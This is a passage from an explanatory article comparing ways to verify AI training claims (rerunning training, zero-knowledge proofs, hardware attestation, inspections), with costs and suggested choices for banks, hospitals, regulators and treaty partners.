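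If the developer is willing to show an auditor everything, repeating the training takes the fewest resources. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training and auditing the logistic regression of Garg and colleagues took 7 seconds in total and 106 kB of storage. The zero-knowledge proof took 600 times as long and used over 3,000 times as much storage, but it kept the data and the model secret.

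### Who would choose which

A bank that has to defend a small scoring model in a dispute could reasonably choose a full proof. The measured part of Garg and colleagues' proof takes 70 minutes on a single processor thread, and the bank needs a proof only when someone challenges the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where confidentiality and certainty matter more than speed. For continuous checks, they discuss methods that reduce computation by proving only a sample and give a statistical guarantee.

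A hospital that pays a company to fine-tune a model on rented servers would be better off with attestation. The cloud provider guards the machines and has little reason to help the company deceive the hospital, so a physical attack is less likely. The hospital also gets evidence about the exact weights it will use.

A regulator overseeing a frontier developer can't rely on attestation alone, because the developer often owns the data center. The regulator would also need seals on the servers, its own random seed, a register of training runs and random checks of individual training steps. Those checks could be zero-knowledge proofs if the developer refuses to let anyone repeat a step, but at current costs the regulator could demand only a few.

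Training claims are hardest to verify between rival states, because each has the resources to attack chips and hide data centres. Ansari counts cryptographic proofs of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. They would therefore be ready in late 2031 at the earliest, counting from his April 2026 paper. States that want an agreement sooner would have to rely on methods such as inspections, whistleblowers and rerunning calculations in a room that both sides guard.
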